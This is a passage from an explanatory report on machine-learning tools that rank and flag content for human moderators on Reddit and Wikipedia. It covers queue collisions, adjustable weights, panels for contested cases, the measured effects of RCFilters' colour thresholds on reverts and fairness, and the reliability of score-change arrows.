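Moderators who work from the same ranking at the same time can also collide, meaning that two or more handle the same item. Nearly three quarters of the survey's respondents had experienced this. Most described collisions as rare or occasional, but some in large teams had them often. To avoid collisions, some moderators started at the bottom or in the middle of the queue. Reddit shows when colleagues are active, but one moderator found these indicators too subtle and unreliable to use.

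*Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) had earlier simulated the problem. Its simulated queue held 100 reports, each needing five units of time. All the moderators saw the reports in the same order, and each chose the first unfinished report 60% of the time and the second otherwise. This rule was based on research showing that people concentrate on the first two search results. Ten moderators took 208 units of time on average to clear the queue, compared with 50 under perfect coordination. Each moderator opened about 60 reports but completed only ten.

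Giving each moderator a different random order cut collisions by 61% and completion time by 54%, averaged over teams of two to ten. Showing half the team the list in reverse cut collisions by 50%. The exact figures mean little for Reddit, because real moderators look beyond the top two items, take breaks and receive new reports as they work. But collisions would affect any team that follows one ranking closely.

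Random order solves the problem of moderators opening the same item, but it discards the risk ranking. A team could keep the ranking and divide the top items among the moderators who are online, or mark items that somebody has already opened. In the simulation, a marker that prevented one potential collision in five made the team about 11% faster.

Ranking by risk could also make the work more distressing. Half of the simulated reports were toxic, and even in random order, the longest run of toxic reports a moderator saw averaged about five. An accurate risk ranking would make these runs far longer by putting nearly all the toxic reports at the top. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan tested an order that alternated toxic and harmless reports, but it sometimes made the runs longer, because moderators who skipped items to avoid collisions could also skip the harmless ones meant to give them a break.

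### Letting moderators choose the weights

CommentIQ, a 2016 research tool for finding good comments on news articles, lets moderators adjust the ranking themselves. Park, Sachar and colleagues describe it in *Supporting Comment Moderators in Identifying High Quality Online News Comments*. They built it for newsrooms such as the *New York Times*, which highlights a small share of comments as "NYT Picks". The newspaper received 6,367 comments on an essay by Vladimir Putin that it published in 2013. It published 4,447 of them and picked 85.

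CommentIQ scores each comment on twelve criteria. Six concern the comment, such as its length, its relevance to the article and how much it draws on personal experience. The other six concern the author's history, including how often editors have picked the author's comments before. The tool multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

priority = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

Here x₁ to x₁₂ are the comment's scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are their weights. Moderators can change any weight, including to a negative value, or choose a preset. The "personal story" preset combines personal experience with length, while "unexpected" favours short comments by authors with a good reputation.

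Park and colleagues set the default weights by training a classifier on 94 picked and 1,574 unpicked comments. Its precision was 13% and its recall was 60%. Picked comments made up just under 6% of the data, so the classifier was more than twice as precise as random selection, but most of its suggestions were wrong. They considered this good enough for a starting point that moderators would adjust.

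Seven journalists from four newspapers tried CommentIQ in sessions averaging about an hour. They understood most of the criteria and could combine them for their own purposes. They also found faults in the scores. The measure of personal experience counted words such as "I" and "we", so very short comments rose to the top. One journalist corrected this by giving more weight to length. The readability score was harder to fix because it measured school grade level, which was not what the journalists meant by readable.

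Unlike the Ranking View, the adjustable weights let moderators see and correct a bad ranking. However, Park and colleagues did not measure whether the journalists found better comments, or found them faster, than with their usual tools. Personal weights would give each member of a team a different list. This might reduce collisions, but team members could apply different standards without noticing.

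### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

A site may want to give extra attention to cases its moderators would disagree on, even if those are not the most harmful. Venire, a tool that Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built for Reddit, recommends such cases for a vote. Its model learns from past decisions to predict how each moderator would rule on a new comment. If M is the predicted share of the team that would remove the comment, the chance that two randomly chosen moderators disagree is about 2M(1 − M), which is highest, at 50%, when the team is evenly split.

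The researchers first tested several rankings in a simulation with 107,620 comments that five people each had rated for toxicity. They used one rater's verdict as the initial decision on each comment in the test set. The top-ranked comments then went to a panel, which added a second rater's verdict and, if the first two disagreed, a third. A decision counted as consistent if it matched the majority verdict of all five raters.

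Ranking by expected disagreement did not seem to improve consistency. The arithmetic of a five-person team shows why:

| Split in the team | One person matches the majority | Panel of three matches the majority | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |

A panel helps less with the most divisive cases because it may include two people from the minority. With a split of 4 to 1, a panel of three always contains at least two members of the majority.

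Ranking cases by the gap between the initial decision and the predicted majority worked better. If a moderator keeps a comment that the model expects 80% of the team to remove, the case goes near the top. With this ranking, sending just over 30% of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them.

The result was weaker in a more realistic test. Koshy and colleagues asked crowdworkers to apply ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to comments from that community. Each training comment had only one verdict, as in a real moderation log. About 60% of cases had to go to a panel for the same benefit. The model was 62% accurate at predicting which cases would be contested, about the same as the crowdworkers.

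Six moderators then used Venire for about 20 minutes each, pretending to be new to ChangeMyView. They started panels when they were unsure, and five also considered doing so when the model's prediction differed from their own view. Most used the prediction to check their own judgement, but one said that when unsure, they would probably follow a confident prediction without asking for a panel, which would defeat the panel's purpose of bringing in other people's judgement.

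Koshy and colleagues have not tested Venire in a live community, where panel members would need time to vote. In an earlier interview, a moderator said that a decision made after three days may no longer matter because the post has disappeared from view. Panels therefore seem better suited to difficult cases that can wait than to disputes about to turn into attacks.

### A queue for good contributions

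*Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) describes the Positive Queue, a browser extension that helps Reddit moderators find and reward good posts rather than find risky ones. It adds seven ways to sort or filter the queue, including by the poster's reputation, the number of newcomers in the comments and a prediction of how well the community will receive the post.

The prediction comes from a separate model for each community, trained to tell posts in the top quarter by Reddit score from those in the bottom half. Average accuracy was 77.5% for posts and 73.6% for comments, but a model that put every item in the bottom half would already reach about 67% if the quarters were equal in size. The models averaged 0.75 for posts but only 0.60 for comments on a measure of how well they ordered the items, where guessing gives 0.5.

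Lambert and colleagues contacted 49 moderation teams but recruited only five participants, four of whom had at least six years of experience. Each searched a copy of 105 posts from a community they moderated. Four used the prediction to sort or filter the list, but the participants then relied mostly on the text, the author's history and their own opinion. Of the 13 posts they chose to reward, the tool had labelled four "Undesirable" or "Highly Undesirable". These labels cover the bottom 40% of predicted scores, so choices unrelated to the prediction would have included about five such posts. With so few posts, the study cannot show whether the ranking helped.

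Two participants wanted to use it to find posts with a high predicted reception but little actual engagement, which might be good contributions that people had overlooked. All five also suggested ways to use the tool against bad behaviour. For example, sorting by the number of comments from newcomers might reveal a coordinated invasion from another community. The same data can evidently support several lists, and moderators will want to switch between them.

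### Items that moderators rarely reach

Any ranking saves time by directing moderators away from the items at the bottom. If the model gives a harmful item a low score, moderators are unlikely to see it and correct the mistake. They quickly notice false alarms because these appear at the top of the list.

Suppose a queue contains 1,000 comments, 50 of them harmful, and moderators have time to read only the 100 with the highest risk scores. They find 30 harmful ones. The site can calculate a precision of 30% from these reviews, but it has no record of the other 20 harmful comments among the 900 that nobody read. If developers treat those 900 as harmless when they retrain the model, they train it to keep giving low scores to comments like the 20 it missed.

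Koshy and colleagues warn that a model trained on logs of moderators' decisions may do worse on the cases they tend to leave alone, because moderators choose which cases to handle. A ranked list would strengthen this bias because the model's scores would influence which cases they choose.

Some harmful comments never enter a queue. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan cite earlier research that found Reddit's moderators remove only about one in ten antisocial comments. That figure covers every stage of moderation, including comments that nobody reported, so better ranking could fix only part of the problem. The Cornell prototype similarly cannot rank disputes on talk pages it does not follow.

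The obvious remedy is to have moderators also check some low-ranked items. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) describes a tool that lets Wikipedia editors choose a set of scored edits and judge whether the scores were right. Editors could use it to look for damaging edits among those that ORES scored as low-risk.

Such checks need to be large to be informative. In the example, a random sample of 90 from the 900 unread comments would contain two harmful ones on average, and would have about a 12% chance of containing none. Moderators would nearly double their reading to find those two comments. A site could spread the reading over several months by adding a few randomly chosen low-ranked items to the queue each day, then combine the results.

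## Coloured flags and their measured effect on decisions

Coloured flags mark the items that score above a threshold, whereas a ranked list leaves moderators to decide how far down to read. Wikipedia's filters for Recent Changes (RCFilters) use ORES scores to flag edits in this way. Because the flags depend on a threshold, researchers could measure their effect on real decisions by comparing edits that scored just above it with edits that scored just below.

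### From a score to three colours

RCFilters compares each edit's ORES score for damage with up to three thresholds. By default, yellow marks edits above the lowest threshold, which "may have problems", orange marks those that "likely have problems", and red marks those that "very likely have problems". An edit that passes the red threshold has also passed the other two.

Wikimedia's developers set a target for each level, such as a minimum precision, and use test edits with known labels to find the score that meets it. The resulting threshold can be so low that a patroller who saw only the number would probably ignore the edit. In one example from *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, a ticket on Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, selecting every edit that scores above 0.148 catches 91% of the damaging ones.

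MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* gives figures for English Wikipedia, where about 5% of edits have problems and about half of those are intentional vandalism. The table applies these figures to 1,000 edits, 50 of which have problems. The help page gives no precision for the middle level, so the table assumes the 45% that Wikimedia's 2023 settings required.

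| Level | Edits that pass | Of these, with problems | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow or stronger | 273 | 41 | 15% | 82% |
| Orange or stronger | 38 | 17 | 45% | 34% |
| Red | 6 | 5 | 90% | 10% |

By default, RCFilters shows only orange and red, which would leave 33 of the 50 problem edits unmarked. Turning on yellow cuts that number to 9 but marks about seven times as many edits. Only about 24 (10%) of the 235 newly marked edits have problems, so most of the new marks would be false alarms.

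Patrollers can change which edits are highlighted and in what colours. According to the filters' source code, in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, users choose a level in their preferences, and the software colours edits at that level and every stricter one. Another preference hides all edits below the chosen level. Users can also assign their own colours, so the same colour can mean different things to different patrollers. The help page suggests highlighting the "likely" level in yellow and the "very likely" level in red, and explains that the two colours blend into orange where both apply. Because the "likely" level includes every "very likely" edit, the worst edits would then appear orange, the standard colour for the middle level.

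### Comparing edits on either side of a threshold

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied RCFilters on 23 language editions of Wikipedia from January 2019 to March 2020. They used regression discontinuity, which here means comparing edits that score just above a flag's threshold with edits that score just below it. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would not isolate the flag's effect, because flagged edits are worse on average and editors would revert more of them even without a flag. If the orange threshold is 0.600, for example, an edit that scores 0.601 gets an orange flag and one that scores 0.599 does not, although the two are almost equally likely to be damaging. If editors revert the edits just above the threshold much more often, the flag is the most likely reason.

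The researchers used edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. Edits at the top of this range are slightly worse than those at the bottom, so they fitted a model that separates the gradual rise in reverts from any sudden jump:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(s − c) + JF + d(s − c)F

Here p is the probability that somebody reverts the edit, s is its score and c is the threshold. F is 1 if the edit has a flag and 0 otherwise. The term b(s − c) represents the gradual rise, d lets the slope change above the threshold, and a is set separately for each language edition because their revert rates can differ. At the threshold, s − c is zero, so flagged and unflagged edits differ only by J, and the flag multiplies the odds of a revert by e to the power of J.

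TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author restored the page to an earlier version within 48 hours. They excluded bot edits. From the millions of edits near the thresholds, they sampled up to 5,000 for each combination of language edition, type of editor and outcome, then weighted the sample to represent the full set. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia. The last column is calculated from the other two.

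| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | 3.4 |
| Orange | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | 2.7 |
| Red | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% | 1.5 |

The orange flag raised the revert rate the most, by about 22 percentage points, compared with 12 for yellow and 7 for red. Yellow raised the odds of a revert the most because editors reverted so few edits just below its threshold. Red had little room to raise the rate, since editors reverted nearly three quarters of the edits even without a red flag. Those edits already qualified for orange, so the red result measures the effect of strengthening an existing warning.

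The comparison between edits just above and just below a threshold is convincing for the yellow and orange flags. Wikipedia editors have little control over an edit's exact ORES score and no practical way to place it just below a threshold. Wikimedia also changed the thresholds over time and set them separately for each edition, so edits are unlikely to have become much worse at exactly those scores by coincidence.

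The red result is less reliable because, on some of the 23 editions, bots revert edits that pass the red threshold. Excluding edits made by bots does not remove reverts made by bots, so some of the 7-point rise may come from bots rather than from patrollers seeing a colour. TeBlunthuis and colleagues think Huggle's use of ORES scores is unlikely to cause a jump at a particular score, because Huggle ranks edits instead of flagging them.

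### Why a hidden colour had such a large effect

The yellow threshold made a surprisingly large difference, given that the default settings do not show yellow. Some patrollers had presumably turned yellow on, but the threshold also controls a filter. The help page recommends filtering the list to edits that "may have problems" and then highlighting the stricter levels. A patroller who follows this advice sees edits just above the yellow threshold, usually without a colour, but not those just below it.

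If many patrollers worked this way, much of the yellow effect came from the filter, not the colour. The orange result is better evidence about colour because a patroller using the broad filter sees edits on both sides of the orange threshold, and only the mark differs. But some patrollers may have filtered the list to the orange level. TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the combined effect of everything that changes at a threshold, and their data do not show which settings each patroller used.

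The size of the jump is also a poor measure of any change in the total number of reverts. Patrollers have limited time, and if they spend more of it on edits just above a threshold, they may spend less on edits just below. Suppose editors would have reverted 10% of both groups without any filters. If the filters shifted patrollers' attention and the rates became 6% below the threshold and 14% above it, the researchers would measure a jump of 8 points although the total had not changed. They tried to compare Wikipedia before and after ORES was introduced, but reverts varied too much over time for them to detect an overall effect.

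The results also apply only to edits with scores near a threshold. They don't show what would happen if an edit with a very low score received a red flag by mistake. A patroller might dismiss the flag as an obvious error, or might search the edit for a fault that isn't there.

### More attention or more deference

Flags could raise reverts in two ways, both of which produce the same jump in the data. A patroller may open an edit because of its colour, judge it independently and find a real problem. Or the patroller may be unsure about the edit and revert it because the software marked it as suspicious. The second would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when one's own evidence points the other way.

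The low revert rate just below the yellow threshold fits the explanation that flags work by drawing patrollers' attention to edits. Many of these edits probably went unread, so showing them to more patrollers would uncover some missed damage. Yellow and orange flags also had less effect on edits by unregistered people, which patrollers already watched closely.

However, a rough comparison suggests that patrollers reverted more flagged edits than were damaging. In the earlier table, about 10% of edits that reach yellow but not orange have problems. Edits just above the yellow threshold should be among the least harmful of these, yet editors reverted about 17% of them. Similarly, about 37% of edits that reach orange but not red have problems, while editors reverted about 47% of those just above the orange threshold.

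This comparison doesn't prove automation bias, because the help page's figures and the 45% setting may not match the thresholds in use in 2019, and editors also revert changes that are not damaging, for example because they prefer the earlier wording. But the figures give reason to doubt that every extra revert removed real damage. To separate the effect of noticing flagged edits from the effect of deferring to the flag, researchers would need to record which edits patrollers opened, then compare decisions on opened edits with and without a visible flag.

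### Which editors the flags affected most

Wikipedia's patrollers have always used clues about the person behind an edit, and one guide to fighting vandalism advises them to "consider the source". During the study, the list of Recent Changes showed an IP address instead of a username for anyone who had not logged in. It also linked to registered editors' user pages, Wikipedia's version of profiles, in blue if the page existed and red if it did not.

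These clues are useful because newcomers and unregistered people break more rules. But patrollers who rely on them can over-profile, scrutinising people with these visible signs too much while missing similar conduct by others. TeBlunthuis and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Paul de Laat, who argued that over-profiling conflicts with Wikipedia's founding principle of equality. They wanted to know whether flags based on the edit's score would make patrollers depend less on the editor's status.

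| Editors | Yellow: below → above | Orange: below → above |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 4.6% → 14.3% | 15.5% → 44.5% |
| Unregistered | 13.5% → 19.2% | 33.5% → 50.2% |
| Difference in percentage points | 8.9 → 4.9 | 18.0 → 5.7 |

Among edits with similar scores, the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors shrank by almost half at the yellow threshold and by two thirds at orange. Near the yellow threshold, an unflagged edit by an unregistered editor was about as likely to be reverted as a flagged edit by a registered editor. At red, the flag had a somewhat larger effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones, though that threshold also triggers some of the bots.

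The researchers describe the narrower gap as a move towards demographic parity, which means that a given decision is equally likely for both groups, whether or not the decisions are right. The gap narrowed because editors reverted many more edits by registered people, although they also reverted edits by unregistered people more often.

In a summary also titled *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis reports that ORES itself was biased against unregistered editors, greatly overestimating the chance that their edits were damaging. The bias arose even though volunteers had labelled the training edits without seeing who made them. He explains the narrower gap by noting that patrollers were already checking unregistered editors, so the flags mainly helped them find damage by registered ones. A biased model can therefore make final decisions more equal if people's own habits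 are even more biased.

The same bias makes the remaining gap more troubling. If ORES overestimates the risk from unregistered editors, then at any given score, such as 0.6, their edits are on average less likely to be damaging than those of registered editors. Fair patrollers would therefore revert them less often, but the actual patrollers reverted them more often, even after a flag.

At the yellow threshold, the revert rate for registered editors without a user page rose from 5.6% to 18.1%, while the rate for those with one rose only from 4.0% to 7.4%. The gap between the two groups grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. Each group made about four million edits near this threshold, so registered editors without a user page received most of the group's extra reverts. With a yellow flag, their revert rate was almost as high as that of unregistered editors.

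The flags therefore did less to bring established editors under scrutiny than the comparison by registration suggests. They mostly affected registered editors who looked new. At the orange and red thresholds, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found no clear difference between editors with and without user pages, but they had too little data to rule one out. Only 687 edits by people with user pages fell near the red threshold.

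The researchers offer several possible reasons for the mixed results. People without user pages may not have been over-profiled, in which case the flags had no unfairness to correct. Or ORES may be biased enough against them to outweigh any benefit. Flags may also replace some clues about a person and reinforce others. For example, a patroller might ignore a missing user page until a yellow mark gives them a reason to doubt the editor. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they could compare nearly identical edits with and without flags, but not nearly identical people with and without user pages.

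TeBlunthuis mentions that Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu later replicated much of the work and found that differences between communities may be another important influence on the effect of the flags.

A count of reverts does not show whether the reverted newcomers keep editing. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that well-meaning newcomers make many of the edits near the yellow threshold, and cite earlier research showing that newcomers are less likely to continue after a sanction. Halfaker, who co-developed ORES, had hoped the scores would lead to gentler treatment. In MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence aims to make Wikipedia friendlier and better* (2015), he blamed patrollers' aggressive behaviour on the speed of their judgements and suggested that a tool could prompt them to message the person. TeBlunthuis and colleagues did not examine whether patrollers sent messages with their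 reverts.

### Reverts that another editor undid

To judge whether flags led to unfair decisions, TeBlunthuis and colleagues looked for what they call controversial reverts, which are reverts that someone other than the original editor or the reverter later undid.

For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that were controversial fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at orange and from 3.33% to 2.92% at red. There was no detectable change at yellow. There was also no detectable change at any level for registered editors without user pages, who had received most of the extra reverts of registered editors at yellow. The effects at orange and red are small. At orange, the flag prevented about three controversial reverts in every 1,000 reverts.

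TeBlunthuis and colleagues take this as evidence that flags lowered the false positive rate of patrollers' decisions. But they measured the share of reverts that somebody undid, whereas a false positive rate is the share of harmless edits that patrollers revert. The two can move in opposite directions when the number of reverts changes. Out of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the orange threshold, patrollers reverted about 335, and others undid about 10 of those reverts. Out of 1,000 just above it, patrollers reverted about 502, and others undid about 14. Each revert above the threshold was slightly less likely to be undone, but patrollers reverted more edits that others thought worth restoring.

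A third party's intervention is also an incomplete sign of a mistake, because many wrongly reverted edits probably go unnoticed, particularly on quiet pages. Somebody who does notice may see the coloured flag and hesitate to defend the edit, so deference to the flag could itself reduce the number of controversial reverts. The result does rule out the possibility that flags caused many reverts so careless that other editors constantly had to undo them.

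### Colour bands or raw numbers

RCFilters groups a continuous score into a few bands, while the Cornell prototype shows the number itself beside its shading. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits with and without a flag, so they did not establish whether bands or numbers lead to better decisions. They did find that a sharp boundary can cause similar edits to be treated very differently. Edits scoring just above the yellow threshold were reverted three times as often as those scoring just below it, although the scores and the edits themselves were almost the same.

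Some researchers question whether flags triggered by thresholds are fair at all and suggest ranking edits, as Huggle does, so that attention follows the likelihood of damage more closely. A ranked list removes the threshold but still gives different ranks to scores that are nearly the same. Showing the scores lets a patroller see when two edits are close, but it may also make the model seem more accurate than it is.

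Bands handle differences between sites better than raw scores do. For each of 19 wikis in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis*, engineers looked for the Revert Risk score that would flag 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. That score was 0.11 on Welsh Wikipedia and 0.94 on Malayalam Wikipedia, so a raw score of 0.5 would badly mislead a patroller who works on both. A band can hide this difference by using a separate threshold for each site.

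Using the same description for different filters can hide differences that patrollers need to know about. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Change language describing "Likely" filters to avoid mentioning "May" filters* lists the precision and recall of the "likely" filter on several wikis in 2017. The description "With medium accuracy, finds an intermediate fraction of problem edits" was used for filters that found anywhere from 14% to 82% of them. The software used a more favourable description on wikis that had no "may" level, so Hebrew Wikipedia's filter was described as "With high accuracy, finds most problem edits." It did find 89% of them, but 49% of the edits it flagged were problem edits, a lower precision than that of most filters with "medium accuracy".

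Developers could keep the bands and state how often edits in each one have problems locally, for example "about 15 of 100 edits with this mark have problems". Patrollers could then judge how much to trust the colour without knowing anything about the model. The figures would also distinguish yellow from red much more clearly than the words "may" and "very likely" do. They would need regular updates because models, thresholds and editors' behaviour change.

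Coloured flags are also hard to use for people who cannot reliably distinguish red, orange and yellow. About one man in twelve is colour-blind, most often to reds and greens. Red also has two meanings in Recent Changes, where a red dot marks a probably damaging edit and a red username marks an editor without a user page. MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/FAQ* describes a letter "r" that flags edits without relying on colour, but one letter cannot distinguish three levels. Different symbols or short labels on each row would work for everyone. In the meantime, a colour-blind patroller can filter the list to one level at a time, but then loses the overview that colours provide.

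### Wikipedia's filters in 2026

Wikis with the older ORES models still have the three coloured levels, but Wikimedia's newer Revert Risk filter has only one level. Engineers discussed copying the "may", "likely" and "very likely" levels, but in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* they planned a single cutoff of 0.95 for all wikis, partly because separate thresholds would be hard to maintain. They later switched to a threshold for each wiki. The filter has no default colour in its source code, so patrollers can use it to narrow the list of edits but do not automatically see a mark beside risky ones.

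In the threshold analysis, engineers use "false positives" to mean the share of unreverted edits that the filter flags, so the roll-out plan's target of fewer than 15% refers to the false positive rate. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives the results for a second group of wikis, using edits from August 2024 to early September 2025. The table combines examples from both groups, with precision and recall calculated from the published counts.

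| Wikipedia | Threshold | Share of edits reverted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 0.11 | 16.6% | 52% | 41% |
| Thai | 0.71 | 6.2% | 86% | 27% |
| German | 0.56 | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Malayalam | 0.94 | 5.9% | 50% | 17% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |

Every wiki in the table has a false positive rate of about 15%, but the share of flagged edits that were reverted varies widely. More than one in four flagged edits on Thai Wikipedia was reverted, while a patroller on Urdu Wikipedia would have to open about 100 flagged edits to find one that was. Some of the unreverted edits may have been damaging edits that nobody noticed, so the true precision could be higher.

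The engineers had planned to drop any wiki where the model produced too many false positives. But they set each threshold to make the false positive rate 15%, so that rate cannot identify such wikis. Precision would identify them, as would the number of flagged edits per patroller, which matters on wikis with few volunteers.

Wikimedia turned the filter on for Thai Wikipedia in December 2025, according to *Enable revertrisk filters in thwiki* on Wikimedia Phabricator. The software then tried to score 5,000 recent edits there and failed on 187. The model does not score page creations, for example. The absence of a flag therefore does not mean that an edit is safe.

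The filter also supplies a list of risky edits to Wikimedia's new dashboard for moderators. Wikimedia expects people with the dashboard to patrol more edits than people without it. That comparison will measure the dashboard's effect on activity, but not on whether decisions are correct. TeBlunthuis and colleagues' method could help with this, since each wiki's single threshold again separates nearly identical edits. Researchers could add a blind review in which experienced editors judge a sample of reverts without seeing the scores.

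Wikimedia developers have also proposed letting Wikipedia's automatic edit filters use the Revert Risk score before an edit is saved, so a filter could act on an edit before any patroller saw it. With the thresholds in the table, this would be a serious mistake on most wikis, because editors would have kept the great majority of the affected edits. A much higher threshold might be acceptable, but it would catch fewer damaging edits.

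Revert Risk predicts only reverts, so if flags themselves cause reverts, those reverts can appear to confirm the model's predictions. The ORES models partly avoided this weakness because they also learned from volunteers' judgements about whether edits were damaging. In the 2021 study, editors reverted 17% of edits just above the yellow threshold and 6% of those just below it, so up to two thirds of the reverts just above the threshold may have happened only because of the flag or filter. If Wikimedia retrained Revert Risk on such data without correcting for this effect, the model could learn to give similar edits even higher scores. Having volunteers judge a sample of edits without seeing any flags would help keep the model's mistakes out of its training data.

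## Score-change arrows: what they compute and when they mislead

A flag or a rank describes a conversation's risk at one moment. The Cornell prototype also has a score-change indicator, an arrow that shows how far the risk score moved with the latest comment. Schluger and colleagues added it so that moderators could easily spot conversations that were escalating fast. The tool subtracts the previous forecast from the latest one:

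change = CRAFT(c₁, …, cₙ) − CRAFT(c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

The arrow points up if the score rose and down if it fell, and a bigger change produces a bigger arrow. The arrows are also coloured, so a large red one pointing up means tension is rising rapidly.

One administrator in the study, P7, would inspect a conversation if the arrow showed its score going up, but said that if the score was going down, "maybe it is not worth inspecting". Skipping a conversation because its score fell is risky, since the score may still be high.

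### Choosing what to compare the latest score with

Suppose a conversation's scores after its first four comments are 0.22, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.49. The changes are +0.09, +0.27 and −0.09. A moderator who checks the list after the fourth comment sees an arrow pointing down, although the score has more than doubled since the first comment. After the third comment, the moderator would have seen a large arrow pointing up.

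A tool could instead show the change since the moderator last opened the conversation, or the change in a smoothed score. A simple way to smooth the scores is to average each new score with the previous smoothed one:

sₙ = 0.5xₙ + 0.5sₙ₋₁

Here xₙ is the latest risk score and sₙ is the smoothed score, which starts at the first risk score. In the example, the smoothed scores are 0.22, 0.265, 0.423 and 0.456.

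| Comparison after the fourth comment | Change | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| With the previous comment | 0.49 − 0.58 = −0.09 | Down |
| With the moderator's last visit, after the first comment | 0.49 − 0.22 = +0.27 | Up |
| With the previous smoothed score | 0.456 − 0.423 = +0.03 | Slightly up |

The change since the last visit seems the most useful for deciding what to reopen, because it covers exactly the comments the moderator has not read. If the moderator had last visited after the third comment, the arrow would point down, but the moderator would already know about the jump to 0.58. However, the tool would have to record each moderator's visits, and two moderators could see opposite arrows for the same conversation. It would also need another starting point, such as the first score, for conversations a moderator has never opened.

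Smoothing makes the arrow steadier but slower to react. If a conversation's score stays at 0.20 and then a comment raises it to 0.60, the smoothed score rises only to 0.40. This delay could matter, since an attack may be only a few comments away.

The prototype's arrow, which compares each score with the previous one, is especially unreliable when one participant is harsher than the other. Suppose two editors take turns and the scores after their comments are 0.40, 0.30, 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50. The arrow points down after every comment by the calmer editor, even though the scores after those comments rise from 0.30 to 0.50. A model that gave too much weight to the latest comment would produce this alternating pattern.

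### Why small arrows are mostly noise

Each risk score contains some error. If rₙ is the true risk and eₙ is the error, the score is xₙ = rₙ + eₙ, and the arrow shows:

xₙ − xₙ₋₁ = (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) + (eₙ − eₙ₋₁)

The arrow therefore contains the errors of both scores. If these errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 0.07 when σ is 0.05. Assuming the errors are normally distributed, roughly one comment in three would then move the score by 0.07 or more even if the true risk did not change. The true change from one comment to the next is also usually smaller than the differences in risk between conversations, so the arrow measures a smaller quantity than a single score does, with more error.

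Errors in successive scores are probably not fully independent. If CRAFT overestimates the risk by 0.10 throughout a discussion because the topic is heated, subtracting one score from the next removes this error. If each score's error has standard deviation σ and successive errors have correlation ρ (rho), the error in the difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The arrow is therefore noisier than the score if ρ is below 0.5 and less noisy if it is above. Schluger and colleagues do not estimate σ or ρ for CRAFT.

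If errors are independent, the smoothing formula above reduces the noise in the arrow from 1.41σ to about 0.58σ. Comparing the current score with the score at the last visit does not reduce the noise, but the true change is usually larger because more comments have arrived. A tool could also show the arrow only when the change exceeds a minimum.

Arrows of the same size can also represent very different changes in risk. The table applies the earlier correction for a site where 5% of conversations derail.

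| Risk score | Change shown | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 → 0.31 | +0.09 | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| 0.49 → 0.58 | +0.09 | 4.8% → 6.8% |
| 0.86 → 0.95 | +0.09 | 24% → 50% |

The last change is far more important than the others, but all three arrows would look the same. Basing the arrow on log odds would help. The correction subtracts the same β from every score's log odds, so β cancels out when the tool subtracts one score's log odds from another's. The three changes would then be 0.47, 0.36 and 1.13, whatever the site's base rate.

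### Similar arrows before different endings

Kim and colleagues published the scores for several real conversations, calculated with Gemma2 9B instead of CRAFT. The arrows in the table follow from those scores.

| Conversation | Scores | Arrows | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView, on Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life | 0.50, 0.59, 0.65, 0.50, 0.59 | Up, up, down, up | Civil |
| ChangeMyView, on the Christian God | 0.35, 0.59, 0.65, 0.47, 0.53 | Up, up, down, up | Rude comment, removed |
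| Wikipedia, on Kepler's third law | 0.02, 0.29, 0.29, 0.44, 0.53, 0.35, 0.41 | Up, none, up, up, down, up | Civil |

The two ChangeMyView conversations have the same sequence of arrows, but only one derailed. The conversation about God shows how a score can fall for the wrong reason. One participant objected that another's comment contributed nothing. The other rewrote the comment in a milder tone but ended with "There, that better?" The score fell by 0.18, apparently because the model did not detect the sarcasm. Under P7's rule, a moderator might have skipped the conversation at that point, two comments before the one that broke the rules. The researchers picked both conversations to illustrate their method, so they do not show how often arrows mislead.

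A rising arrow can mislead moderators about who is at fault. It shows that the score rose after a particular comment, but whoever wrote it may have been responding to prolonged provocation. Schluger and colleagues warn that forecasting models like CRAFT do not represent causes and cannot distinguish the person who provoked a dispute from the person provoked.

### What happens after a score falls

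Tran and colleagues introduced a measure called forecast recovery, which tests whether a model is right to change its mind. A recovery occurs when a conversation's score exceeds the threshold at some point but is back below it at the last forecast before the final comment. The recovery is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if it ends in an attack. The measure is:

Forecast recovery = CR/N − IR/N

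CR is the number of correct recoveries, IR is the number of incorrect ones, and N is the number of test conversations, including those the model never flagged. On ChangeMyView, CRAFT made correct recoveries in 12.0% of conversations and incorrect ones in 7.1%, for a result of +4.9 percentage points. Mistral 7B had +2.9 (8.1% minus 5.2%), and Gemma2 9B, the most accurate model, had +1.8.

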